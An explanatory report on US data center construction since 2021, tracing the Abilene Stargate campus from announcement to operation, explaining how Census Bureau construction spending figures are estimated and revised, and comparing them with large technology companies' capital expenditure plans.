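# US data center construction since 2021, and how much of the announced AI infrastructure will be built

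## From announcement to running computers

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. American companies have built them for decades, but AI has changed the scale. Large technology companies used to build sites of about 50 megawatts (MW), while developers now announce campuses of a gigawatt (GW), a billion watts, which is roughly the demand of a million homes. News reports from 2026 give mixed signals about how many of these campuses will ever run. *Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026) reported that spending on data center construction reached a record annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, almost double the rate a year earlier. That same month, a Colorado news station republished *Tech companies need more data centers* (KRDO, 2026), whose full headline describes nearly half of all planned projects as delayed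 or canceled.

Both can be true because the spending comes from sites already under construction, while the headlines are about plans. A plan can be anything from a roofed building waiting for its chillers to a press release with little behind it. Following one project from beginning to end makes the difference easier to see.

### One campus, stage by stage

The campus in Abilene, Texas, is the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's program of very large data centers. Lancium owns the land and the electrical infrastructure, and Crusoe leases the land and constructs the buildings, according to Baxtel's directory entry *Lancium*. Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses there.

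The first announcement came in December 2021, before Stargate existed. The Development Corporation of Abilene's *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium* (2021) described a planned $2.4 billion campus that would start at 200 MW and could grow past 1 GW. The city annexed more than 800 acres for it that year, and the city and county approved tax abatements. In 2022, Lancium built a 200 MW substation to connect the site to the high-voltage grid. By March 2025, Lancium had a second substation, of 1 GW, under construction (Development Corporation of Abilene, 2025).

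Crusoe (2024) first announced an actual data center in July 2024. It would be 200 MW, with plans to expand on the campus, which was by then 1.2 GW. Bulldozers had started clearing the land some weeks earlier.

Permits and equipment orders overlapped with the building work. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, Crusoe applied for a permit for its own 360 MW gas plant on the site about five months before Stargate's public launch in January 2025, and received approval six days later. A reference page by Lockwood dates the application to January 2025 instead, which shows how rough these histories are even for one of the most closely watched sites in the country. Crusoe ordered ten turbines in December 2024 and another nineteen the following June.

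Vertical construction on the first two buildings began in September 2024, and the first shell (walls and roof only) was complete by December, according to a timeline from Cleanview. Filling the shell with electrical gear, cooling and computers took about nine more months, so a finished shell is weak evidence that a data center is about to open. Oracle delivered its first racks of Nvidia chips in June 2025, and Building 1 was fully running around the end of September.

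*OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a page in a public database by the research organization Epoch AI, tracks the rest of the build through satellite images, filings and company statements. In the table, "IT power" means the power available to the computers alone.

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | Cost, chips included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | 0 (land clearing begins) | 0 | 0 | – |
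| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | $3.9 billion |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | $7.8 billion |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | $15.6 billion |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | $23.4 billion |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion |

The September 2026 row is based on a statement by Oracle. The last row is less certain because Oracle has given no date for the final pair of buildings. Epoch AI reasoned that Building 8 would need as long as Building 3 had needed from a similar state.

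In March 2025 Crusoe (2025) expected to energize the first two buildings, meaning supply the finished buildings with power to run their computers, in the first half of that year and to complete the other six in mid-2026. Racks were arriving in June 2025, so Crusoe may have met the first deadline. Full operation came about three months after that deadline for Building 1 and six months after it for Building 2. The last two buildings were about four months late, if Epoch AI's estimate holds. This is quick by industry standards. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros 2026) notes that the path from land purchase to delivery can take more than four years. The article was written for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data center forecasts, and is partly an advertisement for them. Abilene took almost five years from its first announcement, but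 only sixteen months from land clearing to the first running building.

### Dollars, gigawatts and computing capacity

People who argue about the size of the buildout count different things, and the numbers do not convert neatly into one another.

Dollar figures are hard to compare because some include chips and others don't. Paul Hastings (2024), the law firm that advised Crusoe on the joint venture to finance the first two Abilene buildings, put their cost at $3.4 billion. Epoch AI's figure for the same buildings is $7.8 billion, because it includes the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes to computer hardware and $14 billion to everything else. If an announcement gives a dollar figure without mentioning chips, a reader who assumes wrongly could be off by a factor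 of three in either direction.

Gigawatts have a similar ambiguity. The computers use most of a site's power, but cooling and electrical losses take a share, so the power of the whole facility is typically about 1.3 times the IT power. Crusoe's 1.2 GW and Epoch AI's 824 MW describe the same eight buildings at Abilene. (Multiplying 824 MW by 1.3 gives about 1.07 GW, so the announced figure seems to have some room in it.)

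AI companies want computing capacity, which depends as much on the chips they install as on the power supply. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Microsoft is having two more buildings constructed next to the eight Stargate buildings. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that they will have 672 MW of IT power and 1.48 million H100-equivalents. That is 18% less power than the Stargate buildings but 45% more computing capacity, because Microsoft's site is expected to use a newer generation of chips.

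A groundbreaking may cover only the first phase of an announced campus. In November 2025 the developer CloudBurst started work near San Marcos, Texas, on a first phase of 50 MW, due in the last quarter of 2026. w.media's headline was *CloudBurst breaks ground on 1.2 GW AI data center in Texas* (2025), but this phase is about 4% of that total. CloudBurst plans to build the full 1.2 GW campus in three phases of 400 MW, the first due by 2027, according to Oladimeji (2026), who covered the county's approval of the campus in April. CloudBurst puts its investment at $14.5 billion, or about $12 billion per gigawatt, which can hardly include the chips.

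CloudBurst's public plan is for 50 MW at its San Marcos site in 2026, and it never promised 1.2 GW for that year. But the entry in Cleanview's public tracker, *CloudBurst San Marcos Data Center*, lists a capacity of 1,200 MW and an expected year of 2026. Anyone who adds up such entries will expect 24 times as much from the site that year as the company does. Knuhtsen and colleagues saw no shell on the site in June 2026 and thought even the 50 MW would be late. If they are right, a tally based on the tracker will count 1.2 GW as delayed, although only 50 MW was due.

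### Who builds

A project's chances of being built depend heavily on who is behind it. The safest plans are generally those of hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centers (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), when they build for their own use, because they have the cash and experience. Amazon began an 18-building campus for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, around the time Crusoe started at Abilene. It finished the first 500 MW in June 2025 and passed 1 GW in March 2026, according to Cleanview's reading of satellite images. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that their forecast of how much hyperscalers in North America would build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% over six months. That is some evidence that these plans are steady, though a stable forecast can still be wrong.

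Hyperscalers also rent data centers, and much of the new capacity comes from developers, companies that build data centers to lease or sell. Credible developers usually have a tenant before they start construction. Vantage Data Centers broke ground in December 2025 on a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, that Oracle and OpenAI will use, according to Construction Owners' *Vantage Breaks Ground on 1.4GW Texas Data Center Campus* (2025). In North Dakota, Applied Digital (2025) announced that it had finished the first 50 MW of a campus for the cloud company CoreWeave on time. By July 2026 the campus had reached 175 MW, again on schedule, according to Converge Digest's *Applied Digital Brings 75 MW Phase Online* (2026). Applied Digital itself judged the work to be on time, but a tenant with a contract could dispute that.

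Newer cloud firms such as CoreWeave, which rent out AI chips, have grown very quickly. Their projects are real, but their schedules tend to be optimistic. DataOne, a developer with no earlier data center in the US, is building a 300 MW campus in New Jersey for Nebius, another of these firms. In March 2025 the target was 100 MW by the end of the year. Knuhtsen and colleagues counted the chillers on the roof in mid-December and concluded that about 25 MW was running. Suppliers had delivered late, and the mechanical and electrical work took far longer than the shell. The first 50 MW took ten or eleven months instead of four, which is still very fast for the industry.

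The remaining projects come from landowners and newcomers who have no customer. Energy Abundance announced Data City, a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found no news since the announcement and no sign of work in satellite images. In June 2025 APR Energy announced a 400 MW campus in Texas with a first phase "slated for early 2026", while it was still looking for a developer and a customer. Projects like these, without a customer, secured power, permits or equipment orders, are speculative, but some could still be built. Abilene began as a landowner's plan, and two and a half years passed before Crusoe announced a building there.

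### What "unbuilt" can mean

When a project does not open on schedule, the developer may have canceled it. *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built* (Robb, 2026) reports, citing John O'Brien, an analyst at the Uptime Institute's research arm, that Georgia alone lost 6 GW of large electricity projects in three months of 2025. Yet Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that the research firm Sightline Climate had only nine canceled projects in its database. The two counts do not contradict each other, because Sightline follows individual data center projects and the Georgia figure covers large power users of all kinds.

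Projects are delayed far more often than they are canceled. The "half" in the 2026 headlines comes largely from Sightline's estimate that 30% to 50% of the year's large projects would be delayed, as described in Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*. In the headline of TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed*, this had become "canceled or delayed". Robb's headline made a similar change to Uptime's finding that half of planned data centers either won't be built or will take longer than many expect, which would include a building that opens in 2028 instead of 2026.

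A project can also open at less than its announced size, as O'Brien expects many giant proposals to do, or move to another site. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, developers who face a hostile county board increasingly withdraw before the vote and file again somewhere friendlier. Residents of the first county see a cancellation, but the national total may not change. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) cites $64 billion of planned investment halted in the third quarter of 2026, a figure that is hard to interpret without knowing how much of that investment reappeared elsewhere.

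In March 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to expand in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft took the site. The expansion therefore drops off a list of OpenAI's projects but stays on a list of Texas construction sites.

### What a forecast has to fix

A statement such as "half of planned data centers won't be built" can't be right or wrong without a defined set of projects, a completion date, and a unit of measurement.

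The completion rate, meaning the share of projects finished by a stated date, has to be measured against a fixed list of projects. *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Seets and Radde, 2026) counts more than 1,500 planned data centers. The count includes sites under construction, sites in planning and land that companies hold for later, but excludes anything marked canceled or uncertain. That is reasonable for a study of where data centers are going. But if a regularly updated list of this kind were used to measure the completion rate, failed projects would drop out of the denominator and the rate would be too high.

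Completion dates also change. Of 110 projects due in 2025, 26% were delayed and another 10% quietly revised their target dates, according to Sightline figures in Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). A project that revises its target date will look on time when measured against the new date, so the forecast needs to use the original.

The share of a plan that counts as completed depends on the unit used. In March 2025, Crusoe planned to finish eight buildings in Abilene by mid-2026. On June 30, 2026, the project was unfinished, so a count of completed projects gives zero out of one. Measured by IT power, it was half done according to Epoch AI, which has four buildings running by late May. It was a quarter done according to Cleanview, which relied on a Crusoe press release and listed the third and fourth buildings as still offline in June. By November, the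 share completed would be 100% if Epoch AI is right about the last two buildings.

An example of a testable forecast is that Oracle will have confirmed delivery of all eight Stargate buildings at Abilene, with 824 MW of IT power, by December 31, 2026.

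## Reading the Census Bureau's construction figures

The $105.2 billion figure for October 2026 comes from a monthly US Census Bureau survey that covers construction of every kind. The Bureau's press release counts data centers under private offices, together with general office buildings and financial buildings such as banks. According to an article from NAIOP, the commercial real estate association, the Bureau began to post separate data center figures on July 1, 2024, after years of requests from contractors and others. Those figures are in a spreadsheet on the Bureau's *Historical Value Put in Place* page. The series starts in January 2014 and excludes government-owned data centers.

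### How the survey works

The Bureau measures the value of construction put in place, which is the value of work done at a site during the month, regardless of when the contract was signed or the payment made. A chiller in a warehouse is not counted until a crew installs it.

The U.S. Census Bureau draws the sample for its *Construction Spending* series from project lists compiled by Dodge Data & Analytics, a commercial firm, according to the series' methodology document. The Bureau selects every private project worth $100 million or more, half of those worth $10 million to $100 million, and a smaller share of the rest. Nearly every large AI data center should therefore be in the sample. The Bureau asks each owner for the project's total cost and start date, then for the value of each month's work until the project is complete. Owners may send estimates if their records lack exact values,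 according to the Bureau's *Construction Progress Reporting Surveys*.

The survey is voluntary, and most owners don't respond. In 2025 the average response rate for private nonresidential projects was 17.9%, and the Bureau imputed (estimated) about 78% of the total by value. For a project with no reply, it takes projects of similar size that did report and that started the same number of months ago, calculates the share of their total cost completed that month, and applies that share to the project. Suppose a $2 billion data center is in its tenth month and the owner doesn't reply. If comparable projects completed 4% of their cost in their tenth month, the Bureau enters $80 million. After three months without contact, it stops expecting a reply and imputes every later month as well.

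The comparison groups depend on size and age, not on the type of building, so a data center's imputed progress may come largely from factories or hospitals. If those projects take longer, the imputed figures will understate progress at a site that moves as fast as Crusoe's first building at Abilene. If work at a site has stopped and the owner never replies, the formula will keep adding spending as though work were continuing. It is hard to know how common either error is, because the 17.9% response rate covers all private nonresidential projects, and data center owners may reply more or less often than average. However, in a Bureau analysis of data from 2015 to 2017, projects in the group that the Bureau always samples replied more often than smaller ones, but their replies covered a smaller share of the value, so the very largest projects were probably the least likely to reply.

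The Bureau then adds 25% to its private nonresidential estimates to allow for projects missing from Dodge's lists. That seems high for data centers, since a campus worth hundreds of millions of dollars is hard to overlook. If the lists missed none of them, about $21 billion of October's $105.2 billion would represent projects that do not exist. The Bureau warns that the adjustment may introduce a bias. Growth rates are more reliable than levels, because the same 25% applies in every month.

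### What counts as construction

Axios (2026) described the series as covering only the warehouse-like structures "often referred to as shells". If a shell is just walls and a roof, this is wrong. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Definitions of Construction* covers much more of the building:

| Cost | In the data center series? |
| --- | --- |
| Site preparation, walls and roof | Yes |
| Electrical work, plumbing and central air-conditioning | Yes |
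| Utility connections | Yes |
| Emergency backup power | Yes, though the survey form is less clear |
| Design fees, contractor's profit, and interest and taxes during construction | Yes |
| A power plant on the site | Unclear |
| Racks and servers | No |
| Land | No |
| Maintenance and repairs | No |

It is slightly uncertain whether the figures include backup generators. The definitions list "emergency backup power" as a building service, like heating. But a 2018 version of the U.S. Census Bureau's *Construction Progress Reporting Survey*, the form that owners fill in, tells them to leave out production machinery and gives generators, compressors and computer systems as examples. An owner who reads this literally might leave out the backup generators, and perhaps some of the cooling equipment. The definitions are probably the better guide to what the Bureau intends, since they mention data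 centers by name.

On-site power plants are harder to classify. The Bureau has a separate category for power construction, which includes gas plants and substations, but it has no special rule for a plant that serves one data center. The form also counts auxiliary structures the owner builds within the property lines. Crusoe's 360 MW gas plant at Abilene could therefore be in either category, depending on whether Dodge and the owner treat it as a separate project. As more developers build their own power supply, the data center series may miss a growing share of their campuses' cost.

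The Census series covers most of the electrical and mechanical work on a data center as well as the shell, so a shortage of transformers or electricians can lower the figures. At Abilene, a series that covered only shells would have stopped counting work about nine months before the first building was fully running.

The series leaves out computer hardware, the largest single cost. This is one reason construction spending is so much smaller than the technology companies' capital expenditure.

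### Annual rates and annualized growth

The Bureau reports most of its figures as seasonally adjusted annual rates. Builders do more work in September than in January, so the Bureau removes the usual effect of the season. It then multiplies the result by twelve. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026) reports that builders did $12.8 billion of work on private offices, including data centers, that month. September is normally about 5.6% busier than an average month, so the adjusted figure is $12.1 billion, which gives an annual rate of $145.6 billion.

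October's annual rate for data centers, $105.2 billion, works out to about $8.8 billion a month. Actual US spending on data center construction in calendar year 2026 will be well below $105.2 billion, because the rate was about half as high a year earlier and has risen every month since November 2025, as Peck reported.

Growth figures cause more trouble. October's rate was 8% above September's, which must have been about $97 billion, and 93.9% above that of October 2025, which must have been about $54 billion. Both are plain comparisons of two months. A phrase such as "217% annualized growth since May" is a projection. It takes the rise over five months, about 62%, and works out how much spending would grow if it kept going at the same pace for a year:

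1.617^(12/5) ≈ 3.17, an increase of 217%.

That requires growth of about 10% every month, which is consistent with the recent data. Anirban Basu, the chief economist of the trade association Associated Builders and Contractors, told Peck that spending had risen by at least 8% in each of the past five months. But if the pace continued for a year, spending would reach an annual rate of $333 billion in October 2027. Nobody has observed growth of 217%, and a reader who compares it with the 93.9% might wrongly conclude that growth had more than doubled since an earlier report. Journalists also mix up the terms. Axios wrote that spending in July had risen "at an annualized rate of nearly 60%" from July 2025, but that figure is the change over a year.

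### The series from 2021 to October 2026

Data center construction was a small category at the start of the period. Our World in Data's *How much is the US spending on building data centers?* (2026) shows spending mostly below $1 billion a month through 2022, in 2021 prices. The table shows the rise since then. Figures marked "about" come from dividing a later figure by its published growth rate.

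| Month | Annual rate | Date of release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 and 2022 | mostly below $12 billion (2021 prices) | – |
| May 2023 | about $16 billion | July 2024 |
| May 2024 | $27 billion | July 2024 |
| April 2025 | about $39 billion | June 2026 |
| May 2025 | about $48 billion | July 2026 |
| October 2025 | about $54 billion | December 2026 |
| October 2026 | $105.2 billion | December 2026 |

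Most of the apparent jump between April and May 2025 comes from a large revision the Bureau made between the two releases. The older release gives a lower figure for the same period.

Monthly data center figures for 2026 have to be estimated, because the ones news reports quoted at the time are already out of date. The Bureau's November release gives revised figures for private offices as a whole, which include data centers. In September, the total for private offices was $145.6 billion, of which data centers made up $97 billion and other offices roughly $48 billion. Subtracting the same $48 billion from the totals for the other months gives an estimate for data centers alone.

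| Month in 2026 | Data centers, as first published | All private offices, November release | Data centers, estimated by subtraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | $46.9 billion | – | – |
| April | $50.7 billion | – | – |
| May | $59.3 billion | $115.2 billion | $67 billion |
| June | – | $121.9 billion | $74 billion |
| July | over $75 billion | $130.2 billion | $82 billion |
| August | – | $138.1 billion | $90 billion |
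| September | – | $145.6 billion | $97 billion |
| October | $105.2 billion | – | – |

The estimates for the earlier months may be a billion or two too high, since spending on ordinary offices has been falling. But they fit Basu's statement that every month since May brought a rise of at least 8%. They also suggest that the Bureau's first figures for May and July were about 10% too low.

Other evidence also suggests that May's first figure was too low. Electrical Marketing's *Total Construction in May Stays Steady at $2,210.2 Billion* (2026) reported May data center spending 23% above the year before. A month later, Contractor's *Nonresidential Construction Spending Shows Mixed Trends Amid Data Center Boom* put June spending 7% above May's and 46% above June 2025's. Unless June 2025 was unusually weak, a 7% monthly rise can hardly have doubled annual growth, so the Bureau must have raised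 its May figure to around $65 billion between the two reports.

### Why the 2025 figures changed

In October 2025, Keating wrote in *Data Center Spending Set to Surpass Office Projects* (2025) that spending on data center construction was about to overtake spending on offices for the first time. The following March, Building Design+Construction's *Data center construction spending outpaces office market for the first time* (2026) reported that this had happened in December 2025, when builders did roughly $3.5 billion of work on data centers, or about $44 billion at a seasonally adjusted annual rate. NCCER's *Private Construction Spending Patterns Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) gives the same month. Construction Owners' *Data Centers Overtake Office Construction* (2026) had data centers ahead by $46.9 billion to $43.7 billion in January.

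But in the series that Peck charted in December 2026, data centers overtook offices in April 2025, six months before Keating wrote that this had yet to happen. The writers' accounts differ because the Bureau changed the data, not because any of them misread it.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, December 2025* (2026), released in February, put private office construction spending for September 2025 at an annual rate of $90.0 billion. The bureau's *Value of Construction Put in Place* (2026), released in March, gave the same figure. By the November release, the bureau had revised it up 16%, to $104.4 billion.

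The change came with the annual revision in July 2026. Each monthly release revises the previous two months, but the annual revision, published with the first figures for May, goes back much further. The 2026 revision changed unadjusted figures back to January 2024 and seasonally adjusted figures back to January 2019, according to Engineering Inc.'s *New Data Signals Shift from Manufacturing to Digital Infrastructure* (2026).

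The U.S. Census Bureau revises its construction figures each year to reflect updated seasonal factors, late reports from owners, and new estimates from outside sources, according to the survey description in its *Construction Spending* pages. Seasonal factors can't explain this revision, because the Bureau raised its unadjusted estimate of the work builders had done. For private office construction in the first nine months of 2025, that estimate rose from $67.2 billion in the February release to $77.5 billion in the November release, an increase of 15%.

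Late reports are the most likely cause, because the Bureau imputes so much of the data. When the owner of a large project replies, the Bureau replaces the imputed figures for that project with the reported ones. The reported figures also change the comparison data for other projects, and the Bureau recalculates missing values for the past 24 months with each release. A few late replies from very large sites could therefore change the total for the whole category. The totals alone don't prove this, and some projects may also have moved between categories. The same revision cut the September 2025 figure for private manufacturing construction by 5%, from $214.3 billion to $203.7 billion, so it was not a general increase.

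The revision probably raised the data center figures by around a fifth. Electrical Marketing's *Data Centers Still Sizzling with a +28.7% April YOY Spending Increase* (2026), the last report before the revision, gives a growth rate that implies about $39 billion for April 2025. The next month's report implies about $48 billion for May 2025.

Both figures in a comparison should come from the same release, and a common error is to compare figures from before and after such a revision. The first published figures for April and May 2026, $50.7 billion and $59.3 billion, suggest growth of 17% in one month. But year-over-year growth fell from 28.7% to 23% between the same two reports, because the revision had raised the 2025 figures too. Similarly, comparing the early estimate of $44 billion for December 2025 with October's $105.2 billion gives growth of 139% in ten months, while the current series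 shows less than 94% in twelve months.

### How much error to expect

The Bureau's published margins of error cover only sampling error, which comes from surveying some projects instead of all of them. For private offices, the February release gave a relative standard error of 1.5%, which puts the 90% confidence interval for September 2025's $90.0 billion at about $87.8 billion to $92.2 billion. The Bureau later revised that figure to $104.4 billion, a change more than six times the margin of error. Sampling error is small in a category where the Bureau selects every large project. Missing replies, which the published margin does not cover, are the bigger problem.

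The press release also reports that the figure for all private construction changes by 0.75% on average between the first estimate and the next. This average is easy to misapply to single categories, whose errors partly cancel out in the total. Data center figures for May and July 2026 seem to have changed by more than ten times that average within a few months.

The monthly figures are also noisy. An older Census Bureau table separates the monthly changes in the data center series into a trend and an irregular part. The trend moved by 2.57% in an average month and the irregular part by 4.41%, so a 4% rise in a single month could easily be noise. The Bureau warns that a trend in a specific category can take as long as eight months to establish.

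By that standard, the growth in data center construction is well established, since spending has risen for eleven months in a row. The faster pace since May has lasted only five months. Five consecutive rises of 8% or more are very unlikely to be noise of the usual size, but they could still shrink or grow when late reports arrive. The next annual revision, due in July 2027, would be a good time to recheck them.

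### Adjusting for prices

The Census series is in current dollars, so higher prices for steel or labor raise the figures even if the amount of construction stays the same. No price index exists specifically for data centers, so Our World in Data's *Monthly spending on data center construction in the United States* (2026) adjusts for inflation using the average of two federal indexes, one for new industrial buildings and one for new warehouses. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates US gross domestic product, adopted this approach for data centers in 2025.

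Adjusting for inflation lowers the figures substantially. Spending in January 2026 was a little over $2.4 billion for the month in 2021 prices. The first published Census figure works out at about $3.6 billion of actual work that month in current dollars, so prices must have been roughly 50% above their 2021 level. At January's prices, October's annual rate would be about $70 billion in 2021 dollars, or somewhat less if prices have risen since. That is still around six times the level of late 2022.

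Inflation explains much less of the past year's growth. KPMG's *Construction spending sinks overall* (2026) reports that construction input prices rose 7.2% over the year to July, and KPMG's *Power overtakes manufacturing* (2026) reports that nonresidential input prices rose 8.4% over the year to June. If data center costs rose at a similar rate, the 93.9% increase in spending represents an increase of about 80% in the amount of work. This correction is rough because input prices leave out labor and contractors' margins. Data centers also need far more electrical equipment than warehouses do, and if the price of that equipment has risen faster than general building costs, real growth was lower.

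### The rest of the construction industry

Most other private construction has been flat or falling. The September release makes it possible to compare the larger categories over a year:

| Private construction | September 2025 | September 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offices, including data centers | $104.4 billion | $145.6 billion | +39.5% |
| Power | $153.1 billion | $171.7 billion | +12.1% |
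| Manufacturing | $203.7 billion | $167.2 billion | −17.9% |
| Commercial | $121.3 billion | $115.9 billion | −4.4% |
| Health care | $58.7 billion | $57.7 billion | −1.7% |
| Residential | $931.2 billion | $848.8 billion | −8.9% |

Data centers are therefore responsible for the growth in private nonresidential construction, which rose by 2.3% over the year. Without offices of any kind, including data centers, it would have fallen by 3.6%. That fall was due entirely to manufacturing. Without manufacturing as well, the remaining categories grew by 2.7%, because power construction grew. Data centers still made up only between 4% and 5% of all US construction spending in September.

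The office figure in the press release includes data centers, so someone who read only the release might think that companies were building offices again. Data centers now make up more than two-thirds of private office construction, compared with 11% before the pandemic. The Associated General Contractors of America (AGC, 2026) calculated that private office construction excluding data centers fell 5.5% over the year to April.

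These totals can't establish whether data centers are taking workers, equipment and money away from factories. *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing* (Obando, 2026) quotes Ken Simonson, AGC's chief economist, as saying that other projects are "being held back" despite the demand for data centers and power. Competition for electricians could well be part of the reason, but manufacturing construction was already falling in 2025, after an unusually large boom, and would probably have continued to fall as the factories from that boom were finished. Showing that data centers caused some of the decline would require evidence about particular projects, such as factory owners who canceled because contractors' bids had gone up.

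### From spending to projects

The Census figures are strong evidence that builders are doing far more work on data centers than they were a year ago. Even an error in the level as large as the 25% allowance would not eliminate growth of this size. The figures are also evidence that the boom is not mainly announcements, because they exclude speculative projects with no construction under way.

The Census Bureau's figures are much less useful for predicting what will open. The Bureau asks owners for the total cost and expected completion date of each project, which is very close to what a forecaster needs, but federal law keeps the replies confidential. The public sees only one national total each month. If a developer spends $500 million on a campus and then abandons it, the $500 million stays in the series. The total also doesn't include power capacity, so converting it to gigawatts requires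 an assumption about cost per gigawatt.

Readers can misinterpret even the direction of the series. Spending might rise because developers have started more sites, or because delays and shortages have made existing ones more expensive. It might fall because developers are canceling projects, or because they have just finished a large group of campuses. Basu expects approved projects to sustain the growth for the next few quarters. If spending falls after that, the Census data alone won't show whether developers abandoned the campuses or completed them.

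## Reading the technology companies' spending plans

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta together plan $720 billion to $740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, about seven times October's annual rate of spending on US data center construction. Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and networks, which companies usually report to investors each quarter as one worldwide total. The plans show the scale of funding for the buildout, but only a small part of that money pays for construction in the US.

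### Capex since 2021

The table is in billions of dollars. The figures through 2025 come from the companies' annual reports.

| Company | Fiscal year ends | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Latest plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | December | 55 | 58 | 48 | 78 | 128 | about 220 in 2026 |
| Alphabet | December | 25 | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 in 2026 |
| Meta | December | 19 | 32 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 in 2026 |
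| Microsoft | June | 21 | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | about 170 in calendar 2026 |
| Oracle | May | 2 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | about 50 in the year to May 2026 |

*Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, repeated the $220 billion figure on October 29. Alphabet's range follows from a calculation in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) that the company must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan. Meta's range is from a Chinese summary of its results, *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026). Microsoft's figure is from its *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Oracle's figure is older than the others and reflects what the company expected in December 2025.

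The columns don't cover the same months for every company. Oracle's fiscal 2025 ended in May 2025 and Microsoft's in June, so both miss the second half of a year when spending was rising fast. Microsoft's figures through 2025 also count only cash paid for property and equipment, while its 2026 plan includes some leases. Including such leases, its fiscal 2025 total was about $88 billion.

The companies have said that they expect spending to rise in 2027, but they have given few numbers. Amazon expects its capex to rise significantly, according to 陆 (2026), in *盘后股价下跌超7%，亚马逊高额资本支出“吓坏”华尔街*. Microsoft expects its spending to accelerate in the first half of the year. Goldman Sachs estimates AI-related capex at about $765 billion for 2026 and $1.6 trillion for 2031, based on its model, as cited by Wang and Chen (2026) in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*. Banks like Goldman Sachs earn fees from financing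 this kind of investment.

### What the companies count

Amazon's $220 billion includes robots, semiconductors, satellites and retail warehouses, but most of the money goes to its cloud division, AWS. All five companies' figures include spending abroad and land, which the Census series leaves out. Microsoft added 24 data centers on five continents between July and September.

Capex doesn't include all AI hardware. Alphabet now sells complete systems built around its own AI chips, and products waiting for sale count as inventory. According to Rijo, Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026. The company hasn't explained the increase, but chip systems are a likely cause.

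Leases are the most confusing part of the spending plans. When Microsoft takes a building on a finance lease, it adds the full value of the lease to capex on the day the lease starts. Operating leases never enter capex. US accounting rules use several tests to identify a finance lease. One is whether the lease covers most of the asset's remaining life, which companies commonly take to mean at least 75%.

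In July 2026 Microsoft raised the estimated life of its data centers from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease on a new building now covers 60% of the building's estimated life instead of 100%, so it can be classified as an operating lease, which is not counted in capex. Microsoft (2026) lowered its capex forecast for calendar 2026 to about $175 billion solely because of this accounting change and did not change its investment plans.

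The forecast fell again in October, to about $170 billion, this time because of physical delays. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said outside suppliers had delivered capacity late and some of it would now arrive in the first half of 2027. Microsoft still wants the capacity, so the lower forecast does not indicate a loss of demand.

Capex also excludes many buildings that other companies own. The Census figures include Crusoe's construction work at Abilene as it happens, but Oracle's capex includes it only if Oracle records the buildings as a finance lease.

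### From capex to construction

From July to September, the four largest spenders reported $207 billion of capex ($75.9 billion at Amazon, $51.4 billion at Alphabet, $45.2 billion at Microsoft and $34.9 billion at Meta), an annual rate of about $830 billion. Spending on US data center construction averaged an annual rate of about $90 billion over the same months.

Most of the difference is spending on computers. Alphabet reported that about 60% of its $44.9 billion in capex in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly $27 billion, went to servers, and about 40%, or roughly $18 billion, went to data centers and networking equipment. Microsoft spent about three-quarters of its third-quarter capex on short-lived assets, mainly processors. The table applies each split to all four companies and then removes other spending that the Census series doesn't cover.

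| Step | With Alphabet's split | With Microsoft's split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capex of the four companies, annual rate | $830 billion | $830 billion |
| Without computers (60% or 75%) | $332 billion | $208 billion |
| Without networks, land, warehouses and offices (assumed to be 25% of the rest) | $249 billion | $156 billion |
| Without spending abroad (assumed to be 25% of the rest) | $187 billion | $117 billion |
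| US data center construction, same months | about $90 billion | about $90 billion |

The two 25% figures are guesses, and different guesses would change the result by tens of billions of dollars. Even so, the calculation leaves more money than the Census Bureau reports in construction spending. The true gap is probably wider, because the Census figure also includes buildings that developers put up for other customers.

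Timing explains some of the gap between the companies' capex and the Census Bureau's construction figure. Companies pay deposits on transformers and chillers long before a crew installs them, and when spending is growing this fast, the payments run well ahead of the work. Finance leases, by contrast, are recorded after the work. Microsoft recorded $7.4 billion of them in the third quarter, out of roughly $11 billion spent on long-lived assets, and if most were for data centers, builders had done much of that work in earlier quarters. The Census Bureau may count some on-site power plants in its power category. Its data center figure could also be too low, as the large upward revision of July 2026 suggests. Capex can therefore be used to confirm that construction is growing, but not to predict the level of US construction more closely than within a factor of about two.

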